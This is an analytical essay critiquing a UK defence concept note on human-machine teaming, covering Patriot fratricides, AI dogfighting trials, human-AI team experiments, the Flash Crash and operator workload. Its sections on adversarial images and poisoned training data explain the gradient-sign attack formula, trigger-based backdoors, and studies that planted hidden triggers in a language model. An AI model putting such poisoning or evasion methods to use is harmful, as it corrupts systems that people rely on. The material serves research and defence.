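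Part of this narrowing comes from the game itself. Very strong play tends to produce draws, and The Spectator notes that the organisers of the main engine championship start games from unbalanced positions to avoid too many of them. If both sides are close to perfect, a useful human idea may not change the result. War has no such ceiling, no fixed board and no complete information, so the decline of human help in chess cannot settle what will happen in war. It does, however, remove the note's main example. A person can still help by preparing and choosing the software, but second-guessing its moves adds little measurable benefit.

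### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its crews shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In their other nine engagements in that campaign, American Patriot units successfully defended against ballistic missiles.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's inquiry into the accidents. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at much lower altitudes,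 among friendly aircraft, where misidentification was far more likely.

In the first accident, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had crews put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode.

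That precaution helped to cause the second accident. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. One launcher fired a missile, which found no ballistic missile when its seeker switched on and hit the F-18 instead.

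DCDC concludes from the accidents that "optimised human integration" is critical to guarding against catastrophic error (4.2). The accidents are good evidence for premise 3, that automated systems fail abruptly outside the limits of their design. They are weaker evidence for the remedy, because people were already part of the system both times and nobody ran a comparison with a better-integrated crew. The second time, commanders had just given them an extra chance to intervene. In the calculation above, the crews' *r* was zero in both cases.

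Hawley gives DCDC a partial answer. He blames the Army for telling crews to trust the system without question and for training them in rote drills. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The general who asked for the inquiry also complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. On this view, the accidents happened because there was no real team, and a real one might have prevented them.

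But Hawley is much less hopeful about the remedy than DCDC. After 35 years he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, and he called reliable supervision of this kind "an unreasonable performance expectation", partly because attention and skill fade. The Army added oversight and put similar incidents into its training, but in later tests of new software crews still made the same sort of mistake, particularly when something unexpected happened. He places such systems on a "dangerous middle ground", where the machine is too unreliable to leave alone and the person is badly placed to step in. He says some organisations manage dangerous technology well, including air traffic control and nuclear submarines, but that Patriot units were not among them.

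He also accepts that some engagements leave no time for direct human control. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. The same crew might therefore be right to let the machine fire without approval at missiles but not at aircraft, which fits DCDC's view that context should set the level of automation.

Some errors do more harm than others, so a person can also be worth having in a team even if they make it less accurate. If an air defence system proposes 1,000 engagements, 990 against real threats and ten against friendly aircraft, a crew that stops half of the mistaken shots saves five aircraft. If the crew also blocks 3% of the correct shots, about 30 threats get through. The crew has made the system less accurate, but is still worth having if shooting down one friendly aircraft is more than about six times as bad as letting one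 threat through. That may be so when the threat is a reconnaissance drone over empty desert, but not when it is a ballistic missile heading for a crowded base. The case for human oversight of weapons often depends on this kind of comparison, which DCDC leaves to the commander's judgement of risk (3.12) and does not quantify.

### ALPHA and the AI pilots that followed

DCDC writes that AI "consistently beats Top Gun instructors in air-to-air combat" (4.1), and in footnote 17 that it did so on a computer costing as little as $35. The source is a 2016 paper by Nicholas Ernest and colleagues in the *Journal of Defense Management*, which describes ALPHA, a program that controlled groups of aircraft in a detailed simulator. ALPHA used "fuzzy" rules, which work with degrees (a target can be fairly close, or very close). Its developers tuned the rules by repeatedly keeping and recombining the versions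 that fought best.

ALPHA's best-known human opponent was Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and experienced instructor. (Top Gun is the Navy's school.) Lee never scored a kill against ALPHA in the simulator, and it shot him down every time in long engagements. He was impressed, but he was also one of the paper's authors. Ernest and his colleagues called their results preliminary. They did not test ALPHA in a real aircraft with real sensors and radio links, or test a pilot with ALPHA against ALPHA alone.

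ALPHA's victories therefore show that a machine can beat a person in a simulator, but they don't test either claim about teams. They count slightly against the second claim, because a pilot who loses every fight to a program probably has few useful corrections to offer during one. DCDC presents the result as something observers had read too much into, rather than as evidence for teams. It answers those observers with the chess tournament, which is a poor answer because it concerns a different game and much weaker machines.

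Later tests confirmed that software could outfight people in simulators. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The fights were at close range with guns only. The program had exact data on its opponent's position, which real sensors would not have provided, and took head-on shots that safety rules forbid in training.

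DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to real aircraft. In September 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 without saying who had won. The flights were a considerable advance in control and safety, but they provide little evidence of how the AI's skill compares with a human pilot's.

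In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing had Helsing's program, Centaur, fly a Gripen E fighter in practice long-range combat, including against another real Gripen. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot on board when to fire. This division of labour is closer to what DCDC had in mind than a duel between a person and a program. But the opponent was a fighter with a human pilot, so even a decisive win would have shown only that a pilot and program together beat a pilot alone. A harder test would compare the team with the same Gripen when the program makes every decision.

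### What controlled experiments found

The 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone is valuable because it makes this comparison across 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They extracted 370 effects and expressed each as a standardised difference, so an effect of 0.5 means that the average scores are half a standard deviation apart.

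| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

The evidence supports the first claim much better than the second. A person with AI usually beats a person without it, but the combination beats the better of the two alone only in certain cases. People who were better than the AI gained from its help, presumably because they could also tell when it was wrong. Where the AI was better, people tended to make the results worse, as the reviewer with the high *w* does in the calculation above.

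Decision tasks included spotting fake reviews and diagnosing disease. They resemble the soldier's choice about the figure with a gun, or the Patriot crew's choice about a radar track, so the negative result for these tasks should trouble DCDC most. Creative tasks, such as writing, showed an average gain, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero, and only about a tenth of the effects came from such tasks. If it held up, that gain would be more encouraging for staff who draft plans.

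DCDC could fairly object that few of these experiments tested the kind of team it wants. In most, one person received a recommendation from the AI and chose whether to accept it. Only three divided a job in advance into parts for the person and parts for the AI, and hardly any let people train with the system for long. The review is therefore strong evidence against the idea that adding a person to a machine helps by default, but much weaker evidence against practised crews that move tasks back and forth. It is also dated, because nearly all the experiments used AI much weaker than the systems of 2026. Stronger AI outperforms people on more tasks, and those are the kind of task on which the combination did worst.

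Military research since then has not supplied the missing comparison. Patel, Boardman and colleagues (2025) reviewed British and American work on human-machine teams in *Give us a hand, mate!*. They begin with a sentence very close to the note's claim about the core of future military advantage, but then concede that machines still "fall short of being a team member". They write that people and machines mostly work alongside each other, doing separate jobs in predictable conditions. They expect advances in AI and neuroscience to make closer teamwork possible, including on complex mental tasks. Closer teamwork was therefore still a research goal seven years after DCDC treated the superiority of good teams as something a force could base its plans on.

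Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, are similarly cautious. They find that armed forces want teams because robots are becoming more common, because autonomy promises speed and survival when communications fail, and because AI is still too brittle to work without people nearby. Only the last reason suggests that the person improves the result, and it weakens as machines become more reliable. They add that a great deal is known about building good teams of people, but much less about teams that include machines.

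Civilian studies give some reason for optimism, provided that the person does more than approve or veto the machine's answer. In the Max Planck study of medical diagnosis mentioned earlier, where mixed groups did best, the researchers combined separate answers by a formula, so nobody could override a correct machine on a hunch. The 2026 work on forecasting and on correlated errors, also mentioned earlier, limits where this method can be used, because the method needs people and machines that make different mistakes. The method also takes time. An intelligence staff with a day to decide whether a building is a headquarters could collect independent judgements from several analysts and programs, but a Patriot crew with seconds to judge a radar track could not.

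## Data: too much to read, too little to train on, and open to tampering

People and machines can check each other's judgement only if both have reliable data. DCDC expected sensors to collect more data than staff could read, engineers to struggle to get data for training AI, and enemies to tamper with the data fed to machines. These problems make one another worse, because a force needs training data to automate the reading, and tampering is most dangerous where people no longer look at the data themselves.

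### More than people can read

A single flight by an MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, already generated "between 20 and 40 laptops worth of data" in 2018 (footnote 22). That would be 10 to 20 terabytes if each laptop held 500 gigabytes, though DCDC does not specify a size. It expected later sensors to produce far more data in real time, which staff could not process "without automated support" (2.8). DCDC also complained that the ministry had funded new ways to collect data without matching them with a single information system or automated analysis, and so risked wasting what it collected (3.8).

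DCDC thought existing machine learning could automate most of a headquarters' information handling, with purpose-built AI for jobs such as analysing video and sound (2.9). Machines could also send less data. For example, a drone watching an area might report only enemy units, plus an update on its own condition every three days (footnote 52).

Suppose a day's flying yields 100,000 short video clips, of which 100 show something important. A program finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the unimportant clips. Analysts then have 1,089 clips to watch instead of 100,000, but ten important clips remain among the nearly 99,000 that nobody will watch. Checking a random 1% of those would mean watching another 989 clips for about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the ten.

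DCDC is right that a force cannot use most of what it collects without automation, although it never considers collecting less. The drawback is that people then apply their judgement, which DCDC treats as the main human contribution, mostly to the clips the program has flagged.

### Too little to train on

A force can have a vast archive of video and still be short of training data. An image-recognition program typically learns to spot a missile launcher from pictures in which somebody has marked the launchers. Video is of little use for this if it is unmarked or if the engineers cannot open it.

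In paragraph 1.14, DCDC says much of the ministry's data is fragmented or stuck behind suppliers' proprietary application programming interfaces, the rules software uses to request data from other software. For example, if the company that built a radar's software controls its interface, a rival with better AI may be unable to get the recordings it needs to train and test a product.

DCDC acknowledges that some methods need less data. Footnote 59 mentions AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess at the highest level in four hours by playing against itself. Chess has fixed rules, so a program can generate its own games, but it can't learn from rules what a camouflaged launcher looks like. Exercises with real users could supply some of the missing data, including data on how people behave in the team (4.15).

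Seven years later, the House of Commons Defence Committee described much the same problem in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). One supplier told it that a lot of the ministry's data was not "AI-ready". Contractors and allies held much of the rest, and the ministry could not always identify or share it. Labelling was slow and expensive because the people doing it needed security clearance. The AI company Faculty suggested that reservists could do some of it. Engineers could also use artificial data that imitates real data, but a witness from the defence company Leonardo warned that this would help only if the artificial data was good enough.

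The ministry admitted in its 2022 AI strategy that its data was "too often stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded". In its 2021 data strategy, it had promised data ready for people and machines to use by 2025. The committee concluded that many of the problems described in that strategy persisted.

Divided control may be part of the reason. The National Audit Office, in *The Digital Strategy for Defence* (2022), estimated that the ministry had spent £4.4 billion on digital technology in 2021–22, of which £1.7 billion was outside the direct control of its chief information officer. The ministry also expected to spend £11.7 billion over a decade on updating or replacing old systems. The National Audit Office considered the ministry's strategy strong, but said it had no complete plan for delivering the data, technology and skills, and no clear way to tell whether it was on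 track.

Dependence on suppliers is still a concern across government. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed "vendor lock-in" among four barriers to digital reform and called for a strategy to end it. The committee named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as examples of the large providers the public sector depends on. Its findings cover the public sector as a whole, so they do not show how much defence data is still inaccessible.

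### Who has the systems and the skills

Companies had most of the money and talent too. According to DCDC, several Silicon Valley and Chinese companies spent more each year on AI and robotics research than the US government spent on all research in mathematics, robotics and computer science (1.7). It expected the best systems to stay in civilian hands, and the armed forces to struggle to get them except in a national crisis. Some Western companies had said publicly that they would not work for defence, while certain other states had given themselves legal rights to companies' expertise and data (footnote 5). DCDC made an exception for fields such as stealth, where only the military would lead investment (closing deductions, paragraph 7).

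JCN 1/18 nevertheless called the shortage of skilled people, rather than money or computers, the "major strategic issue for all actors" (1.11). On this view, a country with a small economy could still compete strongly. Russia had good mathematicians and programmers, and Singapore had programmers and a hardware industry (1.9). DCDC recommended early investment in education. The ministry would also need enough of its own experts to judge where AI was worth using and to explain military needs to civilian engineers (1.13).

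Its most concrete suggestion was that the ministry might keep a register of security-cleared British experts in AI and robotics (1.15), an idea that attracted some press interest. DCDC did not say who would run the register, whether people would have to join, or what the ministry could ask of them.

The shortage continued. Forces News reported the auditors' warning that the ministry was struggling to recruit and keep digital specialists, partly because of pay. The House of Commons Defence Committee later heard that the ministry was unclear about which AI skills it needed, and recommended a survey to find out. The historian Lawrence Freedman had told a House of Lords inquiry that some recruits from the private sector would have to "almost halve their pay". The ministry had since introduced a scheme that paid some civil servants up to £18,000 a year extra. About forty senior leaders had taken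 a course on digital leadership, but only one session had so far dealt with AI.

The committee's evidence suggests that a register of UK nationals with security clearance would solve a real but narrow problem. Small AI companies often wait a long time for clearance, and Faculty's head of defence said that a newcomer could not provide a solution without getting it quickly. A register would help such companies find staff who are already cleared. But it would leave out the many people studying or working on AI in Britain who are not British, and it would do nothing about pay. The committee preferred recruiting specialist reservists, arranging placements and making it easier to move between civilian and defence jobs. These measures are more promising because they put experts to work rather than only recording where they are.

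### How a panda becomes a gibbon

DCDC illustrates deception with three pictures (3.4, 3.5). The first is a photograph of a panda, which an image classifier labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The second shows a pattern of tiny colour changes, magnified so that people can see it. The third is the photograph with those changes added. To a person it looks the same as the first, but the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

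The method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who used it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. They calculated the change with this formula:

*η* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

- *x* is the original picture, as a list of numbers for the colours of its pixels.
- *y* is the correct label, "panda".
- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that it acquired in training.
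- *J* is the cost, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Training tries to reduce it.
- ∇ₓ*J* is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the cost would rise or fall if each number in the picture went up slightly.
- "sign" keeps only the direction, replacing each positive entry with +1 and each negative one with −1.
- *ε* is the size of the change, here 0.007, which matches the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image.
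- *η* is the resulting pattern of changes, and the altered picture is *x* + *η*.

Engineers train a model by adjusting *θ* to lower the cost, whereas the attacker leaves *θ* alone and adjusts the picture to raise the cost. If making a pixel slightly redder would make the model's answer worse, the attacker does so, and otherwise makes it slightly less red. The sign function limits every number to the same tiny change. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that a variant using the raw gradient has no such limit and can leave larger differences in parts of the picture.

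Many tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect because they all push the model's output the same way. A simple linear model multiplies each value in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. Changes of size *ε* can therefore shift the total by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. With 150,000 values and weights of 0.01, changes of 0.007 shift the total by 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness.

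DCDC attributes the pattern to "an adversarial AI" (3.5), but an attacker can produce it with one calculation on the target model, without a second AI. The formula also pushes the picture away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon". To aim for a chosen label *t*, an attacker puts *t* in place of *y* and subtracts the change instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out. An enemy could use the original formula to hide a missile launcher from a classifier, and the modified one to make the classifier label a bus as a missile launcher.

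### Using the trick in war

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient directly, and an enemy would not normally have them. But Goodfellow and colleagues report that the same altered picture often fools models with different designs or different training data, so an enemy could work on a similar model and hope that the result carries over. The finding helps to reconcile DCDC's statement that attackers can already fool an AI system without access to its internal workings (2.28) with its statement that they must identify the system's algorithm or training data (3.6). The finding is also a reason to be cautious about relying on civilian technology, because an enemy can practise on any product it can buy.

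The panda attack changes the digital file, whereas an enemy in the field usually has to change what the camera sees. DCDC's other examples are closer to this (3.6). Researchers made self-driving cars misread road signs by putting stickers on the signs, and an artist designed a clothing pattern that makes facial recognition systems detect crowds of faces. Attackers can also hide commands to voice assistants in sounds that people cannot hear.

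The panda picture supports DCDC's case for teams, because a person who looked at it would spot the mistake at once. A headquarters might have its software refer uncertain cases to an analyst, but this software gave the wrong label, "gibbon", a higher confidence score than it had given the correct one, "panda". If an enemy used the same trick to make a launcher look like a lorry, the clip would be among the 99,000 that nobody watches.

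Engineers can make such attacks harder by including altered pictures in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, in a test on handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the improved model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. DCDC suggests having several different methods of assessment vote on the answer (footnote 45). A thermal camera might still detect a hot engine under paint that fools an ordinary camera.

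### Poisoned training data

DCDC calls the panda picture an example of "poisoned" data (3.4), and in 2.14 it applies the same word to stored datasets and incoming information. Researchers normally reserve "poisoning" for tampering with training data. In terms of the formula, the panda attack changes *x* but not *θ*, while poisoning corrupts the examples that determine *θ*, so the two attacks need different defences.

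| | Attack on an input | Poisoning of training data |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | While the system is in use | Before or during training, perhaps years earlier |
| What the enemy must reach | The scene, sensor or signal | The supply of training data |
| What goes wrong | The answer to that input | Potentially many later answers, or only those with a chosen trigger |
| Useful precautions | Training on altered inputs, comparing sensors | Controlling sources, testing the finished model |

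A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular feature, called a trigger. An enemy might, for instance, secretly add training pictures of tanks with a white square on the turret, labelled as lorries. The finished system could pass its tests and then mistake any tank with a white square for a lorry.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of good data can strengthen the effect of a little poisoned data. They trained a small program that recognises handwritten digits on 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then tested whether the patch would make the program misread those other digits, which they had never poisoned.

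With no further data, the program read 9.8% of the patched test digits as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the program almost never made this mistake. The researchers explain that the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4 in the poisoned pictures, so either could account for the label 7. The clean pictures rule out the digit, so the program links the label to the patch. Adding clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the type of clean data matters as well as the amount.

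The same thing happened with a language model. Clarke and colleagues used 5,000 lists of numbers from a model told to answer in German, each requested by a user called "Michael". Training on these lists alone had no visible effect. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, the new model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. No list contained a word of German, so a person checking the data would have found nothing wrong.

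Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and others in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, however much clean data surrounded them. In other earlier experiments, clean data weakened the poison. Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they had made themselves, and they did not test the initial large-scale training of a model. Their results show that the effect is possible, but not how often it would occur in a military system.

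Pooling data from suppliers, allies and the three services would give engineers more to train on, but it would also give an enemy more places to insert poisoned data. Checking each supplier's contribution separately could miss an effect that appears only when the data is combined. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before combining the data, though they have not yet tested this.

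## Speed, and how many machines one person can direct

Checking data for tampering takes time, and DCDC expects future forces to have less of it because machines will shorten the whole OODA loop, from observation to action. It expects sensors to find targets sooner, software to filter and combine reports before anyone reads them (2.11), and machines to then act faster than people can. The effect should be greatest in computer networks, where nothing has to move physically and DCDC expects automated attacks to come "faster than human-controlled defences can respond" (2.16).

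### What a shorter loop does to command

Suppose a drone team takes 100 seconds to find and identify an enemy vehicle, and a person then takes 20 seconds to decide whether to fire. If software cuts the first step to 5 seconds, the total falls from 120 seconds to 25, and the team can act almost five times as often. An enemy that still needs 120 seconds will keep responding to a situation that has already changed.

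The person's 20 seconds used to be a sixth of the loop and are now four-fifths of it. Better software can save only a few more seconds, whereas removing the person would make the loop five times faster again. As machines get faster, the person therefore looks more like the obstacle. DCDC gives a partial answer in footnote 53, which points out that a force need not strike a target as soon as it has identified it, and may do better to keep watching and learn how the enemy's network fits together. A force can wait if the target is a parked command vehicle, but not if it is an incoming missile.

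Better communications had tempted senior officers to watch small actions live and intervene. DCDC also expects the speed of machines to reverse this (3.12). A general could still watch a drone's video of a vehicle, but the vehicle might be gone before the general could learn enough to intervene.

This prediction about incentives could be wrong. A commander who fears an unlawful strike may accept the delay. The technology also makes intervention easier, because a general can look at a control screen as easily as a captain can. Forces News' *Shortening the kill chain* describes British Army tests of Lattice, software from the American company Anduril that lets users monitor and task drones, munitions and F-35 jets from one screen.

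DCDC still wants people to oversee the fastest exchanges, partly to catch unintended interactions between machines (3.13). Its main example of such an interaction comes from the stock market.

### What happened in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. In DCDC's account (2.21), a small trader's "spoofing algorithm" sent banks' automated trading systems into a loop that temporarily cut the market's value by trillions of dollars in under 36 minutes. Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

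Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ran the official inquiry and found a different trigger. They drew partly on work in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* reports that in an earlier sale, the same company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes.

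High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts and rapidly traded them with one another. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. It raised the trading volume, which determined how fast the fund's program sold. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next would be about 900 sales, rising to 7,200 if 80,000 changed hands, even if many of those trades were the same contracts being resold. The E-mini fell 5.1% in those 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

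The small trader was Navinder Singh Sarao, who lived in Britain. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his false orders that day were worth about $170–200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. The court found that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. But he cancelled the main orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, five minutes before the E-mini reached its lowest point.

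DCDC therefore presents one contributor to the crash as the cause. Its figure of "trillions" also looks too high, since the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) puts the sell-off at $1 trillion. Its figure of 36 minutes is about right, but that includes 23 minutes of recovery.

The corrected story supports the first half of DCDC's point better than DCDC's own version does, because the fund's program and the high-frequency traders' programs had separate purposes and their owners did not intend a crash. It gives much less support to the idea that human oversight is the remedy, because a computer stopped the fall. At 2:45:28 the exchange's system automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds because the next trade would have moved the price too far. Prices steadied when trading resumed.

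Many of the people involved made the crash worse. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, describes interviews with trading firms that stopped buying because prices were moving too fast and they could not tell whether their data was wrong. Each firm's caution was sensible, but together they left the market without buyers, and the crash spread to individual shares. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point, and Berman notes that there was less than $25 million in the whole market to buy it at that price. A minute later it was down 36%, its low. Investigators then needed about three months to assemble and analyse the data on share trading, which suggests that nobody could have understood much at the time.

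A military overseer would have similar trouble, so limits set in advance may be more useful than a person watching a screen. A swarm could hold fire automatically if it attacked more than a certain number of targets in a minute. But unlike an exchange, which can pause every trader at once, a commander can pause only one side. Berman found that firms' own automatic pauses had added to the disorder because they began at different times. A force that paused alone would also let its enemy fire unopposed.

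### The defender, and whoever gets there first

DCDC draws a wider conclusion about the kind of force that fast, networked machines favour (3.14 to 3.17). Powerful armies have usually tried to concentrate their forces against a weaker part of the enemy's army. A concentrated force is hard to hide and easy to hit, but a dispersed one is hard to direct and supply, and an enemy can destroy its parts one at a time.

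Machines should make dispersal easier. A drone that can carry out a general instruction needs little radio contact, and drones can share what they find without going through a headquarters. A small, scattered network could then detect and strike a large force as it assembled, while exposing itself only briefly. DCDC infers that this would favour the defender in each fight, as barbed wire, mines and automatic weapons did between the American Civil War and the later years of the First World War (footnote 54).

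Joint Concept Note 1/18 predicts that whoever deploys first will have the advantage in the campaign as a whole. Suppose a force enters a valley on Monday and spreads out its sensors. By Friday its software has a record of normal traffic and radio signals, so an enemy column stands out as soon as it moves. The force has taken the initiative in the campaign and can now fight its battles on the defensive.

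The argument has some weak points. In paragraph 3.14 DCDC writes that machines help an attacker achieve surprise through speed, but in 3.17 that they undercut the traditional advantages of shock. Both can be true, because a machine does not panic but has no initiative when it meets a move it was not designed for, so an attacker might still win by doing something new. An enemy that knows it is being watched could also change what looks normal, perhaps by sending empty lorries through a valley every night until the software stops reporting them.

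If the first side to deploy gains a lasting lead, both sides have a reason to deploy early in a crisis, before either has decided to fight. DCDC does not discuss this political danger.

DCDC words the claim cautiously and asks for laboratory experiments, wargames and live exercises, but reports no results. Later experience gives it some support. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, as saying that Ukraine used a network of linked sensors and weapons to "maul Russian forces in the Donbas". Ukraine was mostly defending there, so this fits the claim about defenders but is not evidence for the one about deploying first.

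### When the machine hands back control

DCDC also wants people to take over when a machine cannot cope, but by then their attention may have drifted and their skills faded (3.9 to 3.11). It quotes an American general, Michael Vane, who described supervising such a machine as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Joint Concept Note 1/18 calls Air France flight 447 a textbook case of skill fade and of failure to understand the situation (footnote 47). On 1 June 2009 the Airbus was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

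The crew had some time to react. An alarm sounded as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and a stall warning sounded repeatedly. They needed to lower the nose, but they never worked out that the aircraft had stalled. In terms of the OODA loop, they observed plenty but failed to orient. DCDC says airline pilots remain essential for the few occasions when the autopilot can no longer cope (3.9), but pilots with a reliable autopilot get the least practice at handling those occasions.

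As well as more engaging tasks for operators, DCDC suggests that staff practise "reversionary modes" (2.14), which means working without the automation. This is the most direct answer to skill fade, though it uses some of the time that automation saves. DCDC also suggests that systems measure operators' workload and take over tasks when operators are overloaded (3.11). That could help with routine work, but people are often overloaded because something has gone wrong. If the machine then takes over the difficult part, the person will understand the problem even less when the machine hands it back.

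### Variable autonomy as a form of mission command

Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to choose how. A commander gives a trusted lieutenant more freedom and takes some of it back when the risks rise. DCDC describes variable autonomy, the adjusting of a machine's level of automation, as "how mission command is applied in an AI age" (4.9). An operator with four drones might leave three circling automatically while flying the fourth along a street by hand.

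The comparison with mission command is limited, because mission command exists to make use of subordinates' initiative, and DCDC writes that an automated system facing an unexpected move "will not possess initiative" (3.14). A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge who finds it destroyed will look for the nearest ford, knowing that the purpose was to stop the enemy crossing, while a drone ordered to watch the bridge may go on watching the rubble. Variable autonomy is closer to delegation that the operator has to keep adjusting, which takes more attention than trusting a good lieutenant.

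The operator also has to know when to adjust it. DCDC asks for automatic alerts that leave enough time to understand the problem, decide and act (4.11). If an alert went off when a drone was 400 metres from a school and flying towards it at 20 metres a second, the operator would have 20 seconds. Noticing the alert and finding the right screen might take 5 seconds, understanding the scene 12 and redirecting the drone 3, which would use all the available time. An alert at 600 metres would add 10 seconds, but it would also go off for many drones that were going to turn away anyway.

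Alerting the operator earlier therefore tends to produce more false alerts. If each of 80 drones gave one false alert every two hours, the operator would receive 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds.

How the system presents alerts can help. Sycara (2016) describes an experiment in which operators dealt with robots that were stuck against obstacles or had failed cameras or maps. It compared simple alarms with two kinds of queue, one in order of arrival and one with the quickest repairs first. Putting the quickest first got the most work done. If three problems take 10, 20 and 60 seconds to fix, doing them in that order solves them after 43 seconds on average, compared with 77 in the reverse order. Weapons need a different rule, because the 60-second problem may be in a drone that is about to attack a friendly vehicle. The software would have to recognise the most dangerous problem and put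 it first.

Alerts cannot help if the machine does not detect its own error. The image classifier that confidently labelled a panda a gibbon would not have raised an alert. Alerts can probably come early enough for problems that build up gradually or can be foreseen by designers, such as low fuel, a weakening radio link or a boundary drawn on a map. For sudden or unrecognised failures, a force would need a person already working on the task, or automatic limits like the exchange's five-second pause.

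### Five machines or eighty

DCDC gives several figures for how much one person can handle, in a box beside paragraph 4.11. Working memory holds about seven items, but only two or three if they keep changing. British Army doctrine limits each commander to five subordinate groups. In the 2016 trials by Dstl and QinetiQ, operators coped with up to four or five systems at once, as long as none needed concentrated attention. They could sustain watching video from four circling drones. Flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took an operator's full attention, so the others went unwatched, intentionally or not.

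A simple formula from robotics helps to explain such numbers. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to put it right again. The largest number of machines that one person can serve, called the *fan-out*, is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone can fly alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While one drone flies alone, the operator has time to serve four others, so the fan-out is 40/10 + 1 = 5. Five drones would keep the operator constantly busy, with no time for the higher-level thinking that DCDC wants people to do. With three drones, the operator would have 20 seconds free in every 50. Five is therefore a ceiling, and a sensible working number would be lower.

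The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time and are all alike. In practice, two may need attention at once, and a force may use several types. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues saw a "critical need" for research on how people work with such mixed groups.

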